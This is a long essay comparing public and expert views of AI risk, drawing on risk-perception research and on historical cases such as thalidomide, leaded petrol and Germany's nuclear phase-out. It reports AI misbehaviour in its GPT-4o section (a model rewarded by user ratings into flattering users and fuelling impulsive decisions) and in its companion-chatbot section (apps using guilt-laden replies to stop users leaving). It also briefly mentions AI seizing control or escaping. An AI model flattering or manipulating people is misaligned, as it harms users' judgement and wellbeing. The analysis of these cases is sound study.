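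The last two rows of the table seem to contradict each other. In 2024, the public was more likely than experts to expect major harm from AI, but in 2026 experts gave a much higher probability of a serious AI disaster. Two years of AI progress may have alarmed the experts, and the surveys recruited different kinds of expert. The wording probably matters too. "Major harm to humans" may bring to mind a machine that turns on people, and 40% of the public told Pew that AI would probably think for itself within 20 years, while 48% of experts thought this unlikely. The Forecasting Research Institute's question sets a much lower threshold for harm. Its forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, which people who know how those systems work can imagine more easily.

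The public also expects AI to be less powerful than experts do. The median expert expected a model to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, while the median member of the public expected this by 2037. Many people seem both to expect less of AI and to like it less than experts do, so it would be wrong to attribute the public's unease to an exaggerated idea of what AI can do.

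By the autumn of 2026, many experts and members of the public wanted AI development to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans wanted it slowed but not stopped. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

The public and experts both worry about losing control of AI. Most Americans in the CBS poll worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* feared that AI capabilities would advance faster than anyone's ability to control them. But in September's AP-NORC poll, about as many Americans wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control, and most also gave high priority to limiting environmental harm. *Pacing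 the Frontier* mentions neither protecting workers nor limiting environmental harm. A pause that lasted only until companies could control self-improving AI would give the employees what they asked for, but it would only briefly delay the loss of Theusch's job.

### Chosen risks and imposed ones

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr published *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, which used the risks society already tolerates to estimate how much risk it will accept. For each of several activities, Starr estimated the deaths per hour of exposure and the benefit in dollars. He compared activities that people choose, such as skiing, hunting and flying private planes, with dangers they can hardly avoid, such as those of the electricity supply. For a similar benefit, people seemed to accept about a thousand times more risk when they chose the activity.

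If that ratio held for AI, someone who would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm from a tool she chose to use would accept only a 1 in a million chance from one imposed on her. Nobody has shown that it does, and chosen and imposed risks are hard to separate for AI. Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, point out that when one side in a legal dispute uses AI, the other side must deal with the consequences whether it uses AI or not.

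Starr's method relies on revealed preference, but people may put up with a death rate because they have never heard of it or have no alternative. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues therefore asked people directly in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978). Their 76 participants came from the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, in Eugene, Oregon. They rated the risk of 30 activities and technologies, from power mowers to surgery, by giving the least risky a 10 and scoring the rest in proportion, so that a 20 meant twice the risk. They also said how much safer each one would have to be for them to accept it, and scored it on nine characteristics, including how voluntary, controllable, new and dreaded its risks were.

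The participants thought most of the current risks were too high. They were willing to accept more risk from things that brought larger benefits, as Starr had supposed. But how much more also depended on the nine characteristics, so voluntariness did not fully explain the difference.

Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) extended the method to 81 hazards and 18 characteristics. Many of the ratings rose and fell together, so factor analysis, a statistical technique, could reduce them mainly to two scales. Slovic called the first "dread risk". Hazards score high on it if people find them frightening, uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic and unfair in who bears the dangers and who gets the benefits. The second, "unknown risk", covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, slow to show their effects and poorly understood by science.

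Dread was the better predictor of how lay people judged risk. The more they dreaded a hazard, the riskier they rated it and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' ratings followed annual deaths much more closely. The League members ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 hazards and X-rays twenty-second, while a group of experts ranked them twentieth and seventh. Yet when researchers asked lay people to estimate annual deaths, their answers were fairly close to the technical figures, so they were using "risk" to mean more than the number of deaths.

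These results are less solid than their fame suggests. The expert group had only 15 members, and League members in one university town were a poor sample of the American public. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg later objected that dread and unfamiliarity predict a group's average rating much better than an individual's. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed nine studies of experts and lay people in 2001 and found little good evidence that expertise itself caused the differences, because the experts often differed from the public in other ways, such as sex and education.

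Sex differences also affect Pew's comparison of experts with the public. Among its experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to be good for the country. Together with the overall result, these figures imply that about three-quarters of the experts were men. If half had been women, the overall figure would have been about 50%, which would narrow the 39-point gap with the public by only six or seven points. Sex therefore explains only a small part of the gap.

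Frontier AI should score high on both of Slovic's scales. It is new, even its makers understand it poorly, a few companies decide when to release it, and the worst outcomes would be catastrophic. A phone's spelling checker has none of these features. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, found that people distinguish between kinds of AI. They tended to support AI that helps a professional, as in medical diagnosis, and to distrust AI that replaces human judgement or threatens civil liberties. Hardly any of the studies covered AI with general, human-level abilities, so most of what researchers know about public attitudes concerns systems much less capable than frontier models.

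### Does the public simply get the facts wrong?

In *Risk and Reason* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who later ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, argues that many disagreements between the public and experts result from public error. People judge a danger by how easily an example comes to mind, he says, and they often focus on a hazard without noticing the benefits they would lose by removing it. In his view, specialists make these mistakes less often, so regulators should rely on their estimates and on a comparison of costs and benefits.

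Strong feelings can also make people ignore probability. Sunstein cites an experiment in which Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a risk. The typical participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid a painful electric shock, the typical participant would pay $7 when the chance was 1% and only $10 when it was 99%. Someone who vividly imagines an AI takeover might likewise fear a 0.1% chance of it about as much as a 10% chance, and a regulator could not use that fear to set a threshold.

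Pew's figures fit the idea that the public overlooks benefits. Experts and the public differed most on whether AI would make people more productive, which 74% of experts and 17% of the public thought very likely. Health forecasts show a similar difference. The median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the public also expected faster progress to save lives, but fewer than experts did.

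If Sunstein is right, people's views should move towards the experts' as they learn more. The evidence so far suggests that they do, slightly. The 2023 deliberative poll made its American participants only four points more positive about AI, which would close little of a 39-point gap. People who become more positive about AI also may not be judging its risks more accurately. Kieslich and colleagues cite research in which people who knew more about AI tended to underestimate its risks. The best test would use questions that events can settle, and on those the public doesn't always overestimate the risk. For example, if experts are right about the chance of a serious AI disaster by 2050, the public underestimates it.

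### Does the public mean something more by risk?

Slovic accepts that people make mistakes, but he thinks their judgements also include considerations that experts leave out. If two plants would each kill one person a year, they are equally risky by a count of deaths. But if one endangers well-paid volunteers and the other endangers neighbours who never agreed to the risk, most people would judge them differently, even knowing that the number of deaths is the same.

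He adds that experts have to choose how to measure risk. For part of the twentieth century, American coal mining became safer by deaths per million tons of coal but more dangerous by deaths per thousand miners, because machines let fewer miners dig more coal. A company manager might prefer the first measure and a union the second. AI companies face a similar choice. If a model makes half as many dangerous errors per million answers as its predecessor but gives four times as many answers, it is safer per answer but makes twice as many dangerous errors in total.

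Differences in who gains and who loses from AI could explain much of the gap between experts and the public. In Pew's survey, 76% of experts thought AI would benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public, and 43% of the public expected it to harm them. Both groups may be right about their own lives. An AI researcher's skills are in demand and a cashier's may soon not be, so the two could agree on every economic forecast and still want AI to arrive at different speeds.

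*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compared economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year, but the groups' policy preferences differed much more. Among economists, 71.8% favoured retraining workers, while only 37.4% supported a universal basic income and 13.7% a government job guarantee. The public supported all three. This is good evidence that people who share a forecast can still prefer different policies. It doesn't prove that only their values differ, because economists may also believe that a job guarantee would work badly.

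If Slovic's account is right, people will object less to a risk when they gain control or a share of the benefits, even if the danger stays the same. One result from the 2023 deliberative poll is consistent with this. Americans became more supportive of chatbots using past conversations only when users knew about it and could delete the conversations. For a user who never deletes anything, the chance of a leak might be the same whether or not those conditions are met. An experiment on frontier models could test the prediction more carefully by holding the stated probability of harm constant and varying who bears the harm, who is paid and who can switch the system off.

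Sunstein replies that some of these values are confused. He says hardly any risk is purely voluntary or purely imposed, and that when people call a risk "involuntary", they often mean that they know little about it or would find it expensive to avoid. This is a fair point about chatbots, since a person may "choose" to use one only because clients expect it. It helps to say exactly what is unfair about a risk, but doing so doesn't resolve the complaint.

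### Do people believe what their group believes?

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argues that people tend to adopt the view of a danger that fits the values of their group. This can be sensible for an ordinary person, because her opinion of climate change has no effect on the climate, but she may lose friends if her group rejects it. Kahan and his colleagues sort people by whether they prefer hierarchy or equality and whether they put the individual or the community first. In their 2012 study of 1,540 American adults, those who were best at science and arithmetic were the most divided along these lines over climate change. If ignorance had caused the disagreement, they should have been the least divided.

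An earlier study is closer to the case of AI, because it dealt with a technology that most participants had barely heard of. In 2009 Kahan's team surveyed about 1,850 Americans on nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small materials. Without further information, the cultural groups hardly differed in their views. Among those who first read a short, balanced account of the risks and benefits, people who favoured individual enterprise became keener on the technology and people who favoured equality and community became more worried.

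Party affiliation explains at most part of how Americans viewed AI in 2026, since majorities of both Democrats and Republicans thought it was developing too quickly. Labow reports that similar shares of each party wanted the government to keep AI under human control and protect workers. They differed more over environmental harm and competition with other countries, which were partisan subjects before anyone linked them to AI. Party could matter more now that President Trump has rejected a slowdown. If Kahan is right, the best-informed Democrats and Republicans will come to disagree most, and people will judge the same safety report differently depending on which politician endorses it.

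Experts' views also vary with where they work. In Pew's survey, 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in private business. Experts in business may trust companies more because they have seen safety staff at work, or because companies pay their salaries. A panel drawn only from industry would make this difference hard to notice.

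### A mistaken objection and a different value

A person might oppose the release of a new chatbot because she has read that every question uses a bottle of water. The claim comes from a 2023 estimate by researchers in California that an older model used about half a litre for every 10 to 50 answers. People who repeated the figure often left out the number of answers. Google reported in 2025 that a typical text question to its Gemini assistant used about a quarter of a millilitre, so a half-litre bottle would cover about 1,900 questions. Google's figure excluded the water that power stations use, but even if the true figure were ten times higher, the bottle would cover nearly 200 questions.

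Her objection about water is a factual mistake that better measurements could correct. She might have a much stronger case if she lived beside a data centre in a dry county, where billions of small withdrawals come from one reservoir, but she would need to cite that reservoir. If she drops her objection after reading the correction, the mistake caused it, but if she moves straight on to another reason, the water probably never bothered her.

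Suppose an illustrator objects to an image generator because the company trained it on her drawings without asking. She knows how training works, accepts that the model is useful and doesn't expect it to hurt anyone. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) found that 31% of AI practitioners but only 4% of the public thought companies should be able to train on copyrighted work without explicit consent. They surveyed only 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public, recruited partly through university mailing lists and Reddit. The exact percentages could be well off, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

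Practitioners may know more about how hard it is to find and pay millions of rights holders. They may also gain from building products faster, as Loakman and Lin note. Neither point addresses the illustrator's objection that a company should ask before taking people's work. Most of the practitioners shared her view, with 64% opposing training without consent. A licence fee or the right to refuse might satisfy her, but more safety tests would not.

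## When did public comfort run ahead of the evidence?

People have accepted dangerous products most readily when the benefit was immediate and the harm was delayed or hard to trace. Thalidomide and leaded petrol are the clearest examples. A 2025 update to ChatGPT went wrong in a similar way within days, and companion chatbots may be another example, though the evidence against them is still thin. Historians remember products like thalidomide because of how much damage those products did, so these cases show how comfort gets ahead of the evidence but not how often it does.

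### Thalidomide

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in 1957 as a safer sedative than barbiturates, the usual sleeping pills of the time. West Germans could buy it over the counter as Contergan, according to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*. *Helen B. Taussig (1898-1986)* reports that it quickly became the most popular sleeping pill in Europe. It reached 46 countries, and doctors gave free samples to patients with morning sickness, which the drug also relieved, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*. *Life situation of women impaired by Thalidomide embryopathy in North Rhine-Westphalia* reports that the manufacturer deliberately gave the impression that pregnant women could take it safely.

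People understandably felt comfortable with the drug, since it worked the same night and someone who took too many tablets usually survived.

But nobody had shown that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy, and by 1960 specialists had reasons to ask whether it was. They knew that hormones given to prevent miscarriages had masculinised some baby girls, and that the antibiotic chloramphenicol was especially toxic to very small babies. Some European doctors also knew that long use of thalidomide could cause peripheral neuritis, a painful and sometimes permanent nerve condition. The neuritis was the main reason West Germany stopped over-the-counter sales, according to *Autobiographical Reflections* by Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the drug for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

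The American company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in September 1960. According to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*, Kelsey had 60 days to respond and could reject the drug outright only by proving it unsafe. She had no such proof, but she could find the application incomplete, which delayed it another 60 days. She and her two fellow reviewers did this repeatedly. Merrell had sent reports from about thirty doctors, but Kelsey considered many of them testimonials rather than scientific studies.

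Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the British Medical Journal about nerve damage in patients who had taken thalidomide for a long time. She reasoned that if a few months of the drug could do this to an adult, up to nine months of it might harm a developing baby. She asked what had happened to pregnant women who took it. Merrell had studied only its use late in pregnancy and was unwilling to do more, though it offered to put a warning on the label. Its representative, Joseph Murray, told her that so many people had used the drug that someone would already have noticed any problem. He was in a hurry because Christmas was the best season for selling sedatives.

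Murray was wrong. Babies in Europe were already being born with hands attached almost directly to their shoulders, a condition called phocomelia, and doctors were looking for the cause in genes, pollution and nuclear fallout. Thalidomide was hard to suspect because it stopped the limbs from forming only if the mother took it during about two weeks of early pregnancy, and she might feel nothing worse than drowsiness. One researcher, H. Weicker, suspected the drug and asked American medical centres whether they had seen similar cases. The only cases reported were in Cincinnati, Merrell's home city. Because Weicker believed thalidomide was sold throughout the United States, the lack of cases elsewhere seemed to clear it.

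In November 1961 the German physician Widukind Lenz linked thalidomide to birth defects, and Grünenthal withdrew the drug. It had injured about 5,000 children in West Germany and at least 10,000 worldwide. The FDA found 17 cases in the United States. About half of the mothers had obtained the drug overseas, and the others had received it through Merrell's trials. Merrell had supplied more than 1,000 doctors and told some of them not to bother much with records. In response, Congress voted unanimously in 1962 for a stricter drug law. It required companies to show the FDA why a drug was safe enough to test on people, and doctors to obtain patients' consent.

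Kelsey did not foresee the disaster. She knew nothing of the births in Europe, was more worried about nerve damage and was not thinking of missing limbs. She describes her objections as largely "on theoretical grounds", because there was no evidence that the drug was safe. Her approach worked and did not require her to guess the right harm, which makes it a better model for a regulator than a lucky prediction. The drawback is that she would have held up a harmless sedative for just as long.

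### Leaded petrol

In December 1921, researchers at General Motors found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, which made more powerful engines possible. Kovarik (2005) reports in *Ethyl* that a penny's worth would treat a gallon. The fuel went on sale in February 1923. Motorists liked the extra power and could barely notice the lead dust leaving their exhaust pipes.

Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and some scientists objected before the first sale of leaded gasoline. Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?* reports that in October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. One of the service's directors opposed an investigation, saying that it might take a year and that ordinary use should show whether there was a risk. When the Surgeon General asked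 about safety, Thomas Midgley, who led the General Motors research, replied that nobody had collected experimental data but that the average street would probably be free of detectable lead.

The public was briefly alarmed after five workers died and 35 suffered severe poisoning in October 1924 at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey that made the additive. Some hallucinated winged insects. New York City banned leaded petrol for more than three years, and Philadelphia and other places banned it for shorter periods. Midgley told reporters that more than 10,000 filling stations and garages had handled the diluted product for over a year without any reported ill effects.

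The day after the fifth death, the US Bureau of Mines also offered reassurance, releasing a study that found little danger to people in the street. General Motors had paid for the research. The Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and its partners had set up to sell the additive, had the right to approve any paper before publication. Harvard scientists criticised the report, and one of them, the lead-poisoning specialist Alice Hamilton, called for a study by a public body beyond suspicion.

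Henderson, a Yale physiologist, correctly predicted in April 1925 that lead poisoning would develop so insidiously that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government recognized the danger, as Mielke (2018) recounts in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*. He wanted companies to prove the additive harmless before selling it.

Most public health experts at a national conference that May disagreed with him. They thought it unfair to ban the fuel without definite proof that it hurt people. Emery Hayhurst, a respected specialist in workplace health, argued that 27 months of wide use should have brought some poisonings to light, but he did not mention that he was a consultant to Ethyl.

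Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of eminent scientists investigated. The committee had 252 men examined in two Ohio cities. Some drove or serviced cars that used leaded petrol, some did the same work with unleaded petrol, and 61 worked in factories with heavy lead dust. The drivers had used leaded petrol for about two years. The tests found some changes in blood cells but no obvious poisoning. In January 1926 the committee reported that it saw no good grounds for a ban.

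The scientists knew how weak this evidence was. They warned that wider use could create very different conditions, and that longer exposure might cause chronic disease in susceptible people. They urged Congress to pay for further research, but the government never did the research. The committee also underestimated how much lead people would breathe. One member based his estimate on a test at Ethyl in which about 70% of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. Independent studies in the 1960s found far more lead in the air.

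Mielke notes that until the 1940s chemists could not measure lead in small enough amounts to understand what petrol was doing to people, so in 1926 the committee had little chance of finding that traces of lead damage children's brains. But it knew that lead builds up in the body, and that a study completed within months, on drivers with about two years' exposure, could not rule out slow harm. The worse mistake was treating its interim answer as final. Kovarik shows that General Motors knew of other ways to stop engine knock, including alcohol blends, while its executives told the public there were none.

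For the next forty years, most research on the subject came from Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director and a university professor. He taught that some lead in the body was natural and harmless below a threshold, which he put at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson reported that the northern atmosphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. He lost research funding over this and nearly lost his job. In 1979 Herbert Needleman linked the lead in children's teeth to poorer learning.

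By the early 1970s, American cars were emitting 200,000 tons of lead a year, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*. Health research helped end this, but so did catalytic converters, which lead ruins. New American cars needed them from 1975 to clean up other pollutants. A rapid phase-down of lead in gasoline followed in 1986, and lead levels in children's blood fell sharply. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* attributes millions of premature deaths worldwide to leaded gasoline, as well as lost intelligence and heart disease.

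In 1924 city governments were right to act on public alarm about leaded petrol, but an expert committee then reassured people. This makes leaded petrol an awkward example for anyone who thinks experts should simply overrule the public.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explains how this happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

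OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a score based on whether users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the new score probably rewarded flattery. It also weakened the main score's influence, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI made other changes at the same time, each of which had looked beneficial by itself.

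Before the release, the company ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it, and the automated tests looked good too. But some of the expert testers, who talk to each model before launch, said it felt slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy.

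OpenAI sided with the users and finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to block future launches over bad behaviour even when user tests look good. It had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but its release process included no test for sycophancy, so it failed to use what it already knew. The testers' hunch looks wise now but is harder to judge, because testers may feel uneasy about many models that turn out fine, and OpenAI does not say how often this happens.

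OpenAI also gives no measure of the harm. It says this kind of behaviour can raise concerns about mental health and risky decisions, but it reports no injuries. Few people could have come to much harm in four days, though a person in a crisis might have.

User approval of GPT-4o was misleading because people liked the fault itself, which was flattery. With thalidomide, the injury was separate from the effect users liked, and a woman who said the drug helped her sleep was correct. A more flattering model might have done even better in GPT-4o's A/B test, so a longer or larger test would not necessarily have exposed the problem. OpenAI needed to measure something other than whether people liked the answers.

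### Companion chatbots

Teenagers began using companion chatbots, which play a friend, partner or fictional character, before researchers knew much about the effects. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) reports that about half of American teenagers used them regularly. That figure may be too high. According to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025), the survey of 1,060 teenagers counted general chatbots such as ChatGPT if people used them as digital friends. A Common Sense Media researcher told Education Week (2025) that some teenagers might have confused the two kinds of chatbot.

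Narrower questions produce much lower figures. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that 16% of teenagers had used a chatbot for casual conversation. In the same 2025 survey, 12%, still about one in eight, had used one for emotional support, according to Courthouse News.

It isn't clear that parents were comfortable with this, because many may not have known about it. More than four in ten children aged 9 to 17 told Common Sense Media (2026) that no parent or guardian had ever talked to them about AI safety. Companion chatbots spread because teenagers liked them and nobody stopped them, which is a weaker kind of acceptance than a parent's informed approval.

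*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the longest study of harm, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a popular companion service, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots intensively, or as companions, tended to continue, and those who continued had slightly lower well-being. This seemed to be mainly because they spent less time with other people.

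These links were small, with indirect effects of about 0.02 or 0.03 standard deviations. That is far too little to notice in any one person, although a small average can hide serious harm to a few. The study also can't establish the cause. Zhang and colleagues measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so some people may have become unhappy first, then withdrawn from their friends and turned to a chatbot for company. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not answer the second survey, and they may have fared better or worse than the rest.

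Other research leaves room for both worry and reassurance:

- *I am here for you* (2025) found that a friend-like style appeals especially to socially and emotionally vulnerable adolescents. Lonely teenagers may therefore choose companions, which would produce a link with loneliness even if the chatbots did no harm.
- *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 183 people to chat with a companion or play word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after it ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. Random assignment makes this strong evidence about cause, but three weeks is too short to reveal a slow harm.
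- The same review describes an audit in which five of six companion apps used manipulative replies, such as appeals to guilt, when users tried to say goodbye. These replies kept people talking for longer.
- *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) sorted Reddit posts relevant to teenagers into 53 topics, including attachment, dependence and disrupted schoolwork. This shows what some users struggle with, but people who post about a problem can't show how common it is.

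Little of this research follows adolescents over time. *Adolescents &amp; Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) notes that many of the relevant studies used adults, whose results may not apply to teenagers. It also reports that consumer chatbots responded inconsistently when researchers posed as teenagers in a health crisis. A company could act on that finding without waiting for a long study. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that publicly shared conversations cannot prove that a chatbot caused self-harm, but adds that bad advice may carry more weight when it comes from a trusted confidant.

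States acted on chatbots without waiting for better studies. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the laws California passed in September 2026 included limits on children's chatbot sessions. Developers there must also assess the risks to children and submit to an independent audit. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that in October New York passed a ban, effective January 2027, on a dozen companion features for under-18s, including flattery and claims to be a real person with emotions. Eight states also sued OpenAI that month, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults.

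Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warns against moral panic. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 state bills and expects many to fail because they copy ineffective rules for social media, such as age checks and blanket bans. Ambrose prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. But researchers take years to document a slow harm, and waiting for them was the mistake with leaded petrol. New York's approach is a reasonable compromise. It leaves the chatbots available and removes features, such as flattery, that children can easily do without, so they lose little if the worry proves unfounded.

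### Why an uneventful year feels like proof

Murray, Midgley and Hayhurst all argued that wide use without reported harm showed their product was safe. Ordinary users reason the same way. Someone who takes a pill, fills a tank or confides in a chatbot gets the benefit immediately. If nothing bad happens, they feel a little safer the next time, and their friends see that they are fine.

Treating the absence of observed harm as evidence of safety is sensible when harm would be quick and obvious. If a restaurant serves a thousand customers and none of them falls ill that night, its soup probably contains no strong, fast-acting poison. This reasoning is less reliable when people would be unlikely to notice the harm.

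Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that a product causes some harm. If a year of use would reveal that harm 95% of the time, a year without reports should lower the regulator's estimate to about 5%. If a year of use would reveal it only 5% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 49%. Public comfort may rise by the same amount in both cases, because people see a year without reports either way.

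Weicker made a subtler version of this mistake. He had the right theory and looked for evidence against it, but most of the American mothers he thought had taken the drug never had. A lack of cases isn't reassuring until we know how many people were exposed, for how long, and whether anyone was looking for them.

### How far exposure grows during the delay

Suppose a new AI product harms some of its users, but the harm becomes visible only after 12 months, and the number of users doubles every 4 months. If the product starts with 1 million users, that number will have doubled three times, to 8 million, by the time the public can see the harm and become less comfortable. If it injures 1 user in 100, about 10,000 people will have visible injuries by then, and another 70,000 will be on course to develop them.

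Whether stopping the product at that point saves the 70,000 depends on how quickly it causes harm. If the harm requires a year of steady use, most of them will escape it. If the harm is done on the first day, as it could be with thalidomide taken in the wrong week of pregnancy, withdrawal comes too late for all of them. The regulator also needs time to recognise the pattern and act. If that takes another 8 months, exposure will double twice more, to 32 times its starting level.

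The growth depends on both the delay and the speed of adoption:

| Delay before harm is visible | Users double every 4 months | Users double every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 2 times |
| 24 months | 64 times | 4 times |

A slower release therefore helps most when the harm takes a long time to appear. But a regulator that paced deployment by public comfort would tend to speed up releases while the harm was still hidden, because comfort rises when nothing seems to be going wrong. The regulator could instead try to detect the harm sooner by studying the earliest users closely, as the committee on leaded petrol wanted to do.

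OpenAI's small trial of the GPT-4o update did not catch the harm because it measured the wrong thing. The harm became visible within days, but by then the company had given the update to everyone. A small trial limits exposure only if it can detect the problem before the full release.

Some dangers from frontier AI might give no early warning. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, or AI systems seized control, the first visible harm could be the catastrophe itself, and public comfort could keep rising until then. Even when warnings come, the public may not respond, as the steady poll results after the hacking incidents of summer 2026 suggest.

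For such dangers, a regulator has to rely on evidence available before the harm occurs, such as tests of what a model can do or reasoning from related cases. Kelsey reasoned this way when she inferred a possible danger in pregnancy from nerve damage in adults. But she could also say that case histories of women who had taken the drug throughout pregnancy would satisfy her. Nobody can supply case histories showing that a new kind of AI system stays under control once it is powerful enough to escape. A regulator that demands proof of safety should therefore say what would count as proof, or its demand becomes a permanent ban.

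Expert judgement does not fully protect the public either. In 1925 most of the public health experts wanted proof of harm before a ban, despite a century of knowledge about lead. Even specialists in birth defects were slow to accept that thalidomide was to blame, because it injured babies at doses that did not harm their mothers. OpenAI's formal tests missed a fault that some of its staff had half noticed. The committee of 1926 came closest to a remedy when it asked for continued research with public money, but for the next forty years the company that sold the lead paid for the research instead.

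## When did public comfort lag behind the evidence?

Public fear probably led to deaths in Germany, where the government closed nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident and coal plants replaced part of their output. Americans may be making a similar mistake about driverless cars, which they trust less than human-driven ones even though the leading company has a strong safety record. Golden Rice and care.data, an English health data scheme, are weaker examples than they first seem. Golden Rice had technical problems as well as opponents, and the patients who objected to care.data had noticed real faults in it.

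### Germany's nuclear phase-out

In March 2011 a tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi power station in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. Within days Germany's chancellor, Angela Merkel, ordered her country's oldest reactors shut down. That summer parliament voted to close eight of Germany's seventeen reactors permanently and the rest by 2022.

Merkel had asked two bodies for advice. The Reactor Safety Commission, a panel of technical specialists, found the German plants better protected than Fukushima against floods and power cuts, though it doubted that all of them would survive the impact of a large airliner. An ethics commission, whose members included bishops and the sociologist Ulrich Beck, recommended giving up nuclear power within a decade. It accepted that Fukushima had changed how people perceived the risks, not the risks themselves. But it argued that an accident in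 a country as technically advanced as Japan gave people a reason to doubt experts who had called such accidents almost impossible.

Opposition to nuclear power in Germany was already decades old when the Fukushima accident happened. An earlier government had legislated a phase-out in 2002, and Merkel had extended the reactors' lives only months before the accident. Two weeks after it, voters in Baden-Württemberg, which conservatives had governed for nearly 60 years, made it the first German state with a Green leader.

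Nuclear power's safety record was much better than its reputation. Our World in Data, a research publication, estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution. It puts nuclear power at 0.03, including the deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima.

*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) estimates that the reactor closures cost about $12 billion a year, with deaths from extra pollution accounting for over 70% of the total. The researchers used hourly power plant data and machine learning to predict which plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. They then estimated how many people the extra pollution killed and put a monetary value on those deaths.

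Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes the early abstract, which estimated 1,100 excess deaths a year. Together these figures imply a value of at least $7.6 million per death. A lower value would give a smaller total cost for the same number of deaths.

In the journal version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) put the cost of the closures at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, down from their earlier estimate of $12 billion (about €11 billion in 2019). Deaths from air pollution still made up most of the cost. The researchers concluded that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the closures worthwhile.

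A rough calculation supports them. Suppose an accident would do €200 billion of damage, somewhat more than the Japanese government's 2016 estimate for Fukushima. Avoiding that risk would be worth €3 billion a year only if the eight closed reactors together had at least a 1.5% chance of such an accident each year, or about one accident every 67 years. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years and had two disasters on that scale. At that rate, eight reactors would have one about every 900 years.

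The most doubtful part of the estimate is what Germany would have done without the phase-out. If the phase-out strengthened political support for wind and solar power, keeping the reactors might have led Germany to build fewer wind farms and burn more coal than the comparison assumes. Germany could also have closed coal plants first, so the deaths resulted from the order of closures as well as from the fear of reactors. Someone might reasonably give extra weight to a disaster that empties whole towns, but the people who breathed the coal smoke hadn't agreed to their risk either.

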